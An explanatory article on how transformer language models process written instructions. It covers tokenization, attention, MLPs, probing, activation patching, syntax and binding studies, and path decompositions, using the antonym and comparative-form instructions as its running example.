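# How Written Instructions Are Represented and Routed Inside Transformer Language Models

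## What happens to a prompt inside a transformer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most models that answer questions and follow instructions, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they do not change while the model answers.

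Yet the same matrices produce very different behaviour when a user types a different instruction. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this by studying how the computations inside a model produce its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's methods and results.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) uses the instructions "Given an adjective, state its antonym" and "Given an adjective, state its comparative form" because the query can stay the same while the right answer changes. If the adjective is "small", the right answer is "big" or "large" under the first instruction and "smaller" under the second.

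### From typed text to vectors

When a user types "Given an adjective, state its antonym. small" into a chat window, software wraps the message in a chat template before the model receives it. The template is a fixed pattern of markers that shows where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. In the "harmony" template, which OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, the user's message becomes a marker that opens the message, the word "user", a marker that opens the content, the typed text, and a closing marker. The prompt then ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant". A system message with general settings, in the same format, usually comes before the user's message.

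Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running open models, shows two chat models that use different markers even though they descend from the same base model. Both would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A chat is one sequence of text that the model continues, so without the closing "assistant" cue, the model may carry on writing the user's message.

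A tokenizer splits this sequence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or template markers, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Common words tend to get one token and rare words several. The antonym instruction has six words and two punctuation marks, but judging by the token positions that Bigoulaeva and colleagues report, it takes up nine tokens in OLMo-2, the family of open models they study. So the tokenizer must split one word, probably "antonym", in two.

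Each token number then selects a vector from the embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for every entry in the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that these vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The embedding of "small" is the same in the antonym prompt, the comparative prompt and a sentence about a small house. Some models add a second vector at this stage to encode the token's position, while others introduce position later, when they compare tokens.

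### Through the layers

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. The smaller OLMo-2 model in the experiments of Bigoulaeva and colleagues has 16 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each of these components computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at a token position the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out the steps that rescale the vectors, layer $\ell$ does the following:

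$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ denotes the vectors entering the layer and $h_\ell$ those leaving it. Because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the components so far. The stream is also the only channel between components, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. A vector that an early head adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

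An attention head moves information between token positions. At every position it multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $t$ with the key at position $t'$ is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The head mixes the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$:

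$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}$$

The divisor, the square root of the number of entries in the query vector, keeps the scores in a workable range. Suppose a head at the position of "small" has scores of 3 for "antonym", 1 for "adjective" and 0 for "small", with every other token negligible. Softmax turns these into proportions of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, so most of what the head adds at "small" comes from "antonym". In the comparative prompt, the instruction's tokens would have different keys and values, so the same head would add a different vector at "small". Elhage and colleagues point out that choosing where to read from is separate from choosing what to read and write. Queries and keys determine which positions a head draws on, while the value and output matrices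 determine what information it takes from them and how that information is represented in its output.

The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to $t$ because a head in this type of model never draws on later tokens. The vectors at the instruction's tokens are therefore the same whether "small" or "tall" follows, so the software that runs the model can compute each token's keys and values once and store them in the key-value cache. The heads compare each new token's queries with the stored keys and add information from the matching values to that token's residual stream, so the model doesn't have to run the instruction's tokens through the layers again.

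Later tokens can access the instruction only through the keys and values stored at each layer. A head in the ninth layer at "small", for example, can use what the first eight layers computed at "antonym" or at the full stop, but not what the ninth or higher layers computed there. Because the instruction comes before "small" here, the vectors at its tokens cannot depend on "small", as they could if the user had typed "small" first.

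The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix $W_1$, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size:

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers $\sigma$ outputs are the MLP's neurons, and a layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A neuron at zero contributes nothing, so which parts of $W_2$ affect the result depends on the input vector. Barez and colleagues say that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

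Researchers want to describe the vectors in terms of units that people can understand, called "features". Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, often a single direction, that predicts a concept and causally affects related behaviour. Single neurons rarely fit this definition because most respond to several unrelated things. This seems to be partly due to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

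In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a group of features for Texas. When they suppressed this group and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy", so a claim that a model has, for example, a feature for antonyms depends partly on the method used to find it.

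### The first output token

After the last layer the model needs the residual vector at only one position, the final one. It rescales this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are scores called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, in which LN is the rescaling step and $h_L$ is the output of the last layer:

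$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process to get the next one.

In a chat, the final position is in the "assistant" cue, a few tokens after "small". What the model has computed at "antonym" and "small" can affect the first token of the reply only if attention heads carry it to that position. That first token may not be the answer. A gpt-oss model begins by naming the channel it will write to, and it often writes out some reasoning before the text meant for the user. Experiments avoid these complications by using simpler prompts. Bigoulaeva and colleagues put the query directly after the instruction and measure the score of the answer word as the next token.

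### Fixed weights, changing activations

An activation is anything the model computes for a particular input, including residual vectors, queries, keys, values, and neuron outputs. The proportions $A_{t,t'}$ are also activations, because the model computes them anew for each prompt. The literature often calls them "attention weights", but they are not parameters.

When a model processes the antonym prompt and then the comparative prompt, every matrix is identical in the two runs. Only the tokens differ, and therefore the activations. Whatever makes one run end in "big" and the other in "smaller" has to pass through those activations, since nothing else connects the typed words to the output. An instruction can change what the matrices multiply, and so what they produce, without changing the matrices themselves. When the conversation ends and the software clears the cache, the instruction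 leaves no trace in the model.

A base model has only learned to continue text, so it might follow the antonym instruction with a second exercise or a list of adjectives. Instruction tuning trains it further on instructions paired with good answers, and often on comparisons between better and worse answers, until carrying out the instruction becomes the likely continuation. OLMo-2 suits this kind of research because its developers released the base model and the versions from later training stages, so researchers can run the same prompt through each one.

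### Probing and patching

Most of the evidence about instructions inside models comes from two methods, which support different conclusions.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the prompt from activations alone. High accuracy shows that the classifier can extract the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues generated 200 rephrasings of each of their instructions and recorded the residual stream at the instruction's last token. A linear probe, which can only separate groups by flat boundaries, distinguished the tasks with more than 98 per cent accuracy in both base and tuned models. The activations clearly contain information about the task, but it is harder to say what kind. Many paraphrases of the antonym instruction will contain the word "antonym" or "opposite", and a probe could succeed by detecting traces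 of those words. Barez and colleagues recommend a standard check, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects the power of the classifier more than the content of the activations.

Activation patching replaces an activation from a model's run on one prompt with the matching activation from its run on a second prompt. If the output moves towards the second run's answer, the patched-in activation encodes a difference between the prompts that affects the output.

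The method in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) would apply to the antonym and comparative pair as follows. We run the antonym prompt with "small" and save the residual vector at the instruction's full stop after, say, the fifth layer. Then we run the comparative prompt with "small", replace the vector at its full stop after the same layer with the saved one, and let the computation continue. We compare the logits of "big" and "smaller" with those from an unpatched run of the comparative prompt. If "big" gains on "smaller", the vector at the full stop contains information that distinguishes the two tasks, and later layers respond to it.

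If nothing changes, the full stop may still play a part, because the heads at "small" can still draw on the keys and values at the word "comparative", which the patch left alone, and that route may be enough to produce "smaller". Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to describe the general problem. Restoring component A alone in a run where both A and B are corrupted has no effect if the behaviour needs both, and damaging A alone in an intact run has no effect if either is enough. Real models contain backups of the second kind. In one study they cite, other components made up for about 70 per cent of the contribution that the researchers had removed.

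Patching an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for that behaviour. Bigoulaeva and colleagues test sufficiency by replacing the whole instruction with a single filler token, patching that token with activations saved from the instruction's last token, and measuring how far the right answer climbs in the ranking of possible next tokens.

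The choice of the second prompt also limits what a patch can reveal. Both instructions in the pair ask for a word related to an adjective, so swapping the activations of components that handle this shared part of the task makes no difference, even if the model depends heavily on them. A different second prompt reveals other components. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates patching with prompts that convey the antonym task through examples. The intact prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small". The corrupted prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", which keeps the format but removes the antonym relation.

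### The picture of a track through the weights

In a standard transformer, every weight matrix in every layer takes part in processing every token, whatever the prompt. The prompt does affect which positions the heads draw on and which neurons become active. This gives some basis to the common comparison with a railway, in which a phrase such as "state its antonym" sends the input down a particular track through the weights. Elhage and colleagues also speak of paths through the model when they break its computation into a sum of simpler terms. But the railway comparison wrongly suggests that the rest of the network is idle. Mixture-of-experts models come closer to it, because a small router in each of their expert layers selects a few MLPs for each token and skips the others. Even in these models, all tokens share the attention matrices.

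The picture is still too vague to be right or wrong. It leaves open what the model has encoded by the end of the phrase, which might be the words, their grammar, the task they describe or some mixture. It also leaves open what is routed. Attention could carry the content of the instruction to the place where the answer forms, or the instruction could change which heads and neurons affect "small" once it arrives. And if phrases map onto something inside the model, each could correspond to a direction in activation space, a set of heads and neurons, or a change in the weights that would have the same effect as typing the phrase.

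## How words, phrases and grammar are encoded

One answer is that the model has parsed the instruction by the end of "state its antonym". In linguistics and computing, a parser works out how the parts of a sentence fit together, usually as a tree that later steps use. For this phrase, the tree would connect "antonym" to "state" as its object and "its" to "antonym". A separate link would connect "its" to "adjective", the word it refers to. Transformers have no component designed for parsing, so if a model parses, the parse must lie in the vectors at the token positions or in the attention between them.

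### Joining the pieces of a word

A model has to process word pieces before it can process grammar. Tokenizers split words by statistical criteria, and the pieces often have nothing to do with the word's meaning. In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, "northeastern" becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Because attention can't draw on later tokens, the model first has the whole word at the last piece.

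In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict, from the residual vector at one position, the token at that position or just before it. At the last token of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy falls sharply within the early layers, even for predicting that last token itself. Accuracy also falls at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at "Star" or at tokens in general. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the individual tokens as it builds a representation of the whole word or name.

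They turned this into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens running from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token $i$ places away. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if that token belongs to the sequence and $-1$ if it does not. If a tokenizer splits "antonym" into "ant" and "onym", the score rises when the probes at "onym" stop recovering "onym" and "ant", and falls when the probes at either piece stop recovering the words before "antonym".

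With this score, Feucht and colleagues extracted about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7b. About 45 per cent of these were multi-token words or names, but the list contained fewer than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the text. For the newer Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of the sequences were words or names, although others were plausible units such as "gold medalists". Erasure is therefore some evidence that tokens form a unit, but it is a poor way to detect words. A linear probe's failure also doesn't show that the information is gone, because the model may have re-encoded it in a form the probe can't read.

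Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether the last piece comes to represent the whole word. They took words that Llama-2-7b normally receives as one token and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Around layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80 per cent of the time. When they introduced a typing error instead, the figure was about 40 per cent.

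Words like "northeastern" are split into pieces, so they have no embedding of their own to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues instead put the last piece's vector into a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of X. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original word in 64 per cent of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the model itself turns the vector back into the word. But the model could not recover 23 per cent of the words from any layer, so it may not represent every word as a unit.

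When a word is split into pieces, Kaplan and colleagues found that the last piece draws heavily on the earlier ones in the first two or three layers and then almost ignores them. A few layers later, some MLP outputs begin to resemble the whole word, before the residual vector does. Removing those outputs, which occur in about 5 per cent of layers, cut the recovery of split words from 85 to 18 per cent. In another test, the model was asked for the capitals of countries whose names had been cut in two, and it was right 88 per cent of the time. Removing random MLP outputs reduced this to 74 per cent, and removing the ones that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that attention gathers the pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon".

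*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) uses activation patching to separate the two steps. In Llama-2-7b, "po" and "or" combine well: near the top of the model, the vector at "or" closely matches the one for "poor" as a single token. "Err" and "or" combine badly. Since both words end in the same piece, the difference must reach "or" through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output at the last piece from the word that combined well into the run for the word that combined badly. Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53 per cent of the gap to the successful word's representation. They then tried pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". For these, patching the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the second layer's MLP output closed 53 per cent. This suggests that attention brings in a signal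 from the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

They found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. Models that learn a separate vector for every position needed five to ten layers. Models with rotary position encoding, which builds relative distance into the comparison of queries and keys, needed one to five.

Busigin and Pinter doubt that the MLP looks words up, because when they scaled its output up from zero, the match with the whole word improved smoothly, with no threshold. This seems a weak argument, since scaling the result of a lookup would also have a graded effect. In any case, Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to a word. It is still unclear whether the MLP retrieves a stored word or computes a new combination. It is even less clear for words like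 "antonym" if they never occur as one token, because Busigin and Pinter could study only words that do.

Ordinary phrases fuse less than split words do. The same patch on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6 per cent of the gap, against 51 per cent for split words on a comparable measure. So after the early layers, the model probably still represents "state its antonym" as three separate words and has not yet computed how they relate, if it ever does.

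### Reading grammar out of a model

Much of the early evidence about grammar comes from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in missing words, so its heads can draw on words to the right as well as to the left. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated the word that receives the most attention from a head as that head's prediction of a grammatical partner, and compared the predictions of all 144 heads with linguists' annotations.

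Some heads specialised in one kind of link between words. One linked direct objects to their verbs with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent for the best fixed rule, which always picks the word two places to the left. Another linked words like "the" to their nouns with 94 per cent accuracy. A third linked pronouns to something they refer to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for choosing the nearest candidate. In the antonym instruction, heads like these would attend from "antonym" to "state" and from "its" to "adjective".

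No single head did well at grammar as a whole. The best one found 34.5 per cent of all links, compared with 26.3 per cent for a rule that always picks the next word. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, reached the same conclusion for BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. Clark and colleagues also trained a classifier on the attention of all heads together, along with vectors for the words. The classifier found 77 per cent of the links, so the grammatical information is spread over many heads. High attention is not always a sign of importance. In BERT's middle layers, more than half of the attention goes to a marker that separates texts, and changing that attention hardly affects the output.

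Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole trees in the vectors. Their idea was to measure how far apart two words are in a sentence's tree by counting the links between them. They then searched for a single matrix $B$ that makes the vectors reproduce these counts for every pair of words in every sentence:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

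In "state its antonym", "antonym" is one link away from each of the other two words, which are two links apart. If $B$ mapped "state" to the point (0, 0), "antonym" to (1, 0) and "its" to (1, 1), the squared distances would match these link counts exactly. The distances are enough to rebuild the tree, because words at distance one must be neighbours. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that distances and undirected trees determine each other.

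The probe recovered 82.5 per cent of the links in newspaper sentences when applied to the larger version of BERT. It recovered 59.8 per cent from word vectors that had passed through a network with random weights, and linking each word to the next recovered 48.9 per cent. The matrix needed no more than 64 to 128 output dimensions, although the vectors have 1,024, so the tree takes up a small part of the space. Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows the original protocol at every layer, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) builds on it to study how the tree develops across layers.

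These trees lack the type and direction of each link, which a parser would supply. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the distances were meant to capture only whether a link exists. Hewitt and Manning also trained a probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, but depth doesn't supply all the missing information. In "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", both nouns are one link below the verb, so neither distance nor depth shows who chased whom.

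The result also depends on the probe. Hewitt and Manning expected a deeper network to recover trees more accurately from the same vectors, but they kept their probe simple to test one claim about the geometry. As with any probe, even a perfect score would not show that the model uses the tree, which might be a by-product of other information the model needs.

### Changing the grammar to see what follows

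To find out whether a model uses grammatical information, researchers have to alter that information and see whether the output changes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) does this with garden-path sentences, whose opening suggests one structure but allows another. One example starts "After the politician signed the bill". If a comma follows, the bill is what the politician signed. If "was" follows, "the bill" is the subject of a new clause, and the politician signed something unspecified. Comparing the probabilities of the two tokens shows which reading the model favours.

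Hanna and Mueller broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would shift the balance between the comma and "was". In Pythia-70m, a very small model, 65 features mattered for sentences of this type. Most responded to a single word, such as "the", but in the upper layers some responded to subjects, some to objects and some to the ends of subordinate clauses.

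The model normally preferred the comma. Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill". They also switched the end-of-clause features on at "signed" and off at "bill". The model then preferred "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. These results provide evidence, which probing could not, that Pythia-70m has internal features for grammatical roles and that its prediction of the next word depends on them.

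Unlike a textbook parser, the model had features for both readings active at the same time, so it had not settled on one parse tree. The analysis is incomplete, because the selected features alone do not reproduce the model's behaviour. They scored 3.48 for these sentences and 0.20 for another type, on a scale where 1 means that they do.

Hanna and Mueller then asked questions about these sentences, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". Pythia-70m could not answer such questions, so they used Gemma-2-2b, which got 71 to 83 per cent right, depending on the type of sentence. The features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those behind its next-word predictions. Changing the features for subjects and objects barely affected the answers, and many of the features that did matter simply made "Yes" or "No" more likely.

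That finding counts against the idea that models parse instructions, because following an instruction is more like answering a question than predicting how a sentence continues. A model might use the link between "state" and "antonym" to predict the end of the instruction, but identify the task from the word "antonym" alone.

### Keeping track of what belongs to what

Some instructions contain several tasks that apply to different words. To follow "State the antonym of small and the comparative form of tall", the model must match each task to the right adjective. Researchers call the problem of keeping track of these pairings the binding problem.

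*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how models link entities to their attributes, using prompts about people and places. In one prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. The model may have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt links Bob to Thailand, so the model's activations must contain that link.

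Their hypothesis is that the model labels the two members of each pair with a matching mark, which they call a binding ID. The mark is a vector added to the representation of the person or the country:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is a person, $a$ is a country and $k$ is the number of the pair, counting from zero. Alice's vector is $f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0)$ and France's is $f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0)$. Bob's vector includes $b_E(1)$ and Thailand's includes $b_A(1)$. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose vector includes $b_A(1)$.

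If this is right, swapping the marks should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ by averaging over many prompts. They added it to the activations of the first country and subtracted it from those of the second, so that France had Bob's mark and Thailand had Alice's. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less. Swapping the people's marks instead had the same effect. Swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent, and using random vectors in place of the difference did not hurt accuracy. The recovery is the most convincing result, because two edits that merely damaged the model would not cancel out.

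*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists longer than the easy case of two pairs, on nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The prevailing view is that a model finds an answer through its place in the list. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the model uses "pie" to find the second group, then uses that group's position to find "Ann". The paper found two further mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the group that contains the word in the question. In the reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer to the answer word itself. This pointer helps when the answer comes before the question's word in the list, as "Ann" comes before "pie", because the vector at "Ann" cannot contain information about a later word.

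To tell the mechanisms apart, they made pairs of prompts like these:

| | List | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second prompt | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? |

They then moved the residual vector at the final token from the second prompt into the original prompt, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If that vector encodes a place in the list, the answer should change from "tea" to "jam", which is in the original prompt's second group. If it encodes the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it encodes a pointer to the answer word, the answer should be "pie".

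In lists of 20 groups, position determined the model's answer for groups at the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour, because the positional signal became too diffuse to pick out one group, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the models' next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

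Binding is closer to parsing than anything probes have found, because it links particular words and the model's answer depends on those links. But it uses a mixture of overlapping cues rather than a parse tree, and one of these cues becomes unreliable as the list grows.

### Negation

"Do not state its antonym" contains all the words of the original instruction but asks for the opposite. To follow it, a model must recognize the word "not" and use the grammar to determine its scope, meaning the part of the sentence it applies to.

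Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested these abilities separately in GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, using ten solved examples and no written instruction. Both models identified the negation word in 62 to 64 per cent of sentences, about as often as they produced the right antonym in a comparison task. Scores for scope depended on the answer format. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation applies to "call customer service often". Qwen3-4B was right 76 per cent of the time when it had to copy out the affected words, 33 per cent when it had to give only the last of them, and never when it had to label every word with a 0 or a 1. The labelling task also demands careful counting, but one would expect a model with a clear representation of scope to name the last word correctly more often than this.

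Yanaka and Yamamoto then extracted function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of selected attention heads, and similar vectors from the residual stream. A function vector can make a model perform a task without examples. They tested both kinds of vector only on sentences that the model had got right when given examples. The vectors for finding the negation word reached roughly 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, while those for finding its scope reached 0 to 50 per cent.

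The models may still represent scope despite this result. Copying out a phrase takes several tokens, and one fixed vector may be a poor way to trigger that. The experiment also used examples rather than written instructions. Still, these models seem to handle negation much better at the level of the word than at the level of grammar.

### Words that matter apart from their meaning

If a model worked from the meaning of an instruction, adding words that don't change the meaning should make no difference. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superfluous Instruction* with sentences such as "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". They replaced "unrelated" with synonyms and "text" with eight nouns characteristic of FLAN, a collection of templates for instruction tuning, and tested the resulting sentences on three models tuned on those templates.

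Without the extra phrase, the largest model, FLAN-UL2, scored 53 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It scored about 52 with "unrelated answers" and its variants, but only about 18 with "unrelated questions". The two phrases have the same grammar, and neither rules out a correct answer, so the difference must come from the nouns. Suzuki and colleagues think the models had overfitted to the wording of the templates and reacted to the nouns regardless of context.

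A score of 18 is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The model probably often wrote something other than one of the options, which exact-match scoring counts as an error. So the word "questions" may have impaired the model's ability to produce the right kind of output more than its knowledge of the answers.

The effect varied widely among the three models. The smallest, FLAN-T5 XL, lost only about one point on the same test when the noun changed. All three models are several years old and learned from the same fixed templates, so current models may be less sensitive. Suzuki and colleagues did not look at activations either. But in FLAN-UL2, two phrases with the same meaning led to very different output, so its activations at the end of the instruction must encode more than the instruction's meaning.

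### In what sense a model parses an instruction

A language model can be described as partly parsing a prompt. Some relations between the prompt's words change the vectors at later tokens, and some later computation depends on those changes, but traces of the individual words remain and can affect the output directly. In conventional computing, the steps after parsing use only the structure the parser produces, so rewriting a line of code without changing its parse tree doesn't change what the program does. FLAN-UL2's output, however, can change when an instruction is reworded but keeps the same structure, and nobody has found a tree inside a language model that plays the role of a parse tree for instructions.

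It is unknown how much even this partial parsing helps a model follow the antonym and comparative instructions. A model could tell them apart by the word "antonym" or "comparative" alone. A stricter test would use two prompts with the same words in a different order, such as "State the antonym of small, not its comparative form" and "State the comparative form of small, not its antonym". The correct answers are "big" and "smaller", respectively. If a model gets both right, patching activations between the two prompts would show at which tokens and layers the word order begins to matter.

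## What a path through the weights is

Patching can show at which tokens and layers an instruction begins to matter. To describe how its effect gets from there to the answer, we need an exact definition of a path. In a transformer, a path is a chain of components from one input token to the output scores. Elhage and colleagues find such paths by multiplying out the model's equations, mostly for models without MLPs, because the algebra works cleanly for attention but not for an MLP's nonlinear function.

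### Multiplying out the equations

A model with no layers computes its logits by multiplying the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $x_t$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $t$ and zeros elsewhere, the logits are $W_U W_E\,x_t$. The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a score for every pair of tokens, so the model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

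Now add one layer of attention heads and leave out the rescaling steps. The value and output matrices of each head $a$ can merge into one, $W_{OV}^a = W_O^a W_V^a$, because the mixing in between is only a weighted sum. The residual vector at position $t$ is then the embedding plus whatever the heads add, and multiplying this sum by $W_U$ gives the logits:

$$\text{logits}_t = W_U W_E\,x_t + \sum_a \sum_{t' \le t} A^a_{t,t'}\; W_U W_{OV}^a W_E\,x_{t'}$$

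The first term is the direct path, which is the same table as in the model without layers. Each head adds one more term, in which $A^a_{t,t'}$ is the fraction of head $a$'s attention from position $t$ that goes to position $t'$.

A head $b$ in a second layer reads vectors that are already sums. Multiplying out gives it one term for the embeddings and one for the output of each first-layer head. The terms that pass through two heads have this form:

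$$\sum_{t' \le t} \Big(\sum_{s} A^b_{t,s}\,A^a_{s,t'}\Big)\; W_U W_{OV}^b W_{OV}^a W_E\,x_{t'}$$

Head $a$ copies information from position $t'$ to position $s$, and head $b$ then copies it from $s$ to $t$. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention proportions and matrix.

Earlier in 2021, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had proved in *Attention is not all you need* that this works for any number of layers. In their theorem, the output of an attention-only network is a sum over paths. Each path contributes a product of weight matrices, which is the same for every input, multiplied by a product of attention proportions, which depends on the input.

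In a toy model of this arithmetic, each residual vector has two entries, one for the adjective and one for the task. "Small" has the embedding (1, 0), "antonym" has (0, 1), "comparative" has (0, −1) and the full stop has (0, 0). The logit of "big" is the sum of the two entries, and the logit of "smaller" is the adjective entry minus the task entry. Head $a$ in the first layer copies the task entry and doubles it, and head $b$ in the second layer copies it and triples it.

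The prompt is "antonym . small". Suppose that head $a$ takes 0.8 of its input from "antonym" when it works at the full stop and 0.5 when it works at "small". Head $b$ at "small" takes half from the full stop and half from "small" itself. Four paths then contribute to the logit of "big":

| Path | Factor from the prompt | Factor from the weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small" directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
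| "antonym", head $a$ at "small" | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| "antonym", head $a$ at the full stop, head $b$ at "small" | 0.8 × 0.5 | 2 × 3 | 2.4 |
| "antonym", head $a$ at "small", head $b$ at "small" | 0.5 × 0.5 | 2 × 3 | 1.5 |

The total is 5.9, and running the model layer by layer gives the same number. After the first layer, the task entry is 1.6 at the full stop and 1 at "small". Head $b$ adds 3.9, three times their average, so "small" ends up with the vector (1, 4.9). That gives "big" a score of 5.9 and "smaller" a score of −3.9. Replacing "antonym" with "comparative" doesn't change the weights or the list of paths. If the attention proportions also stay the same, every path from the task word changes sign and the two scores swap.

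In a real model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix $W_U W_{OV}^a W_E$ for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues examined the largest entries in small one-layer models and found that most heads copy. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the score of the token they attended to, or of similar tokens.

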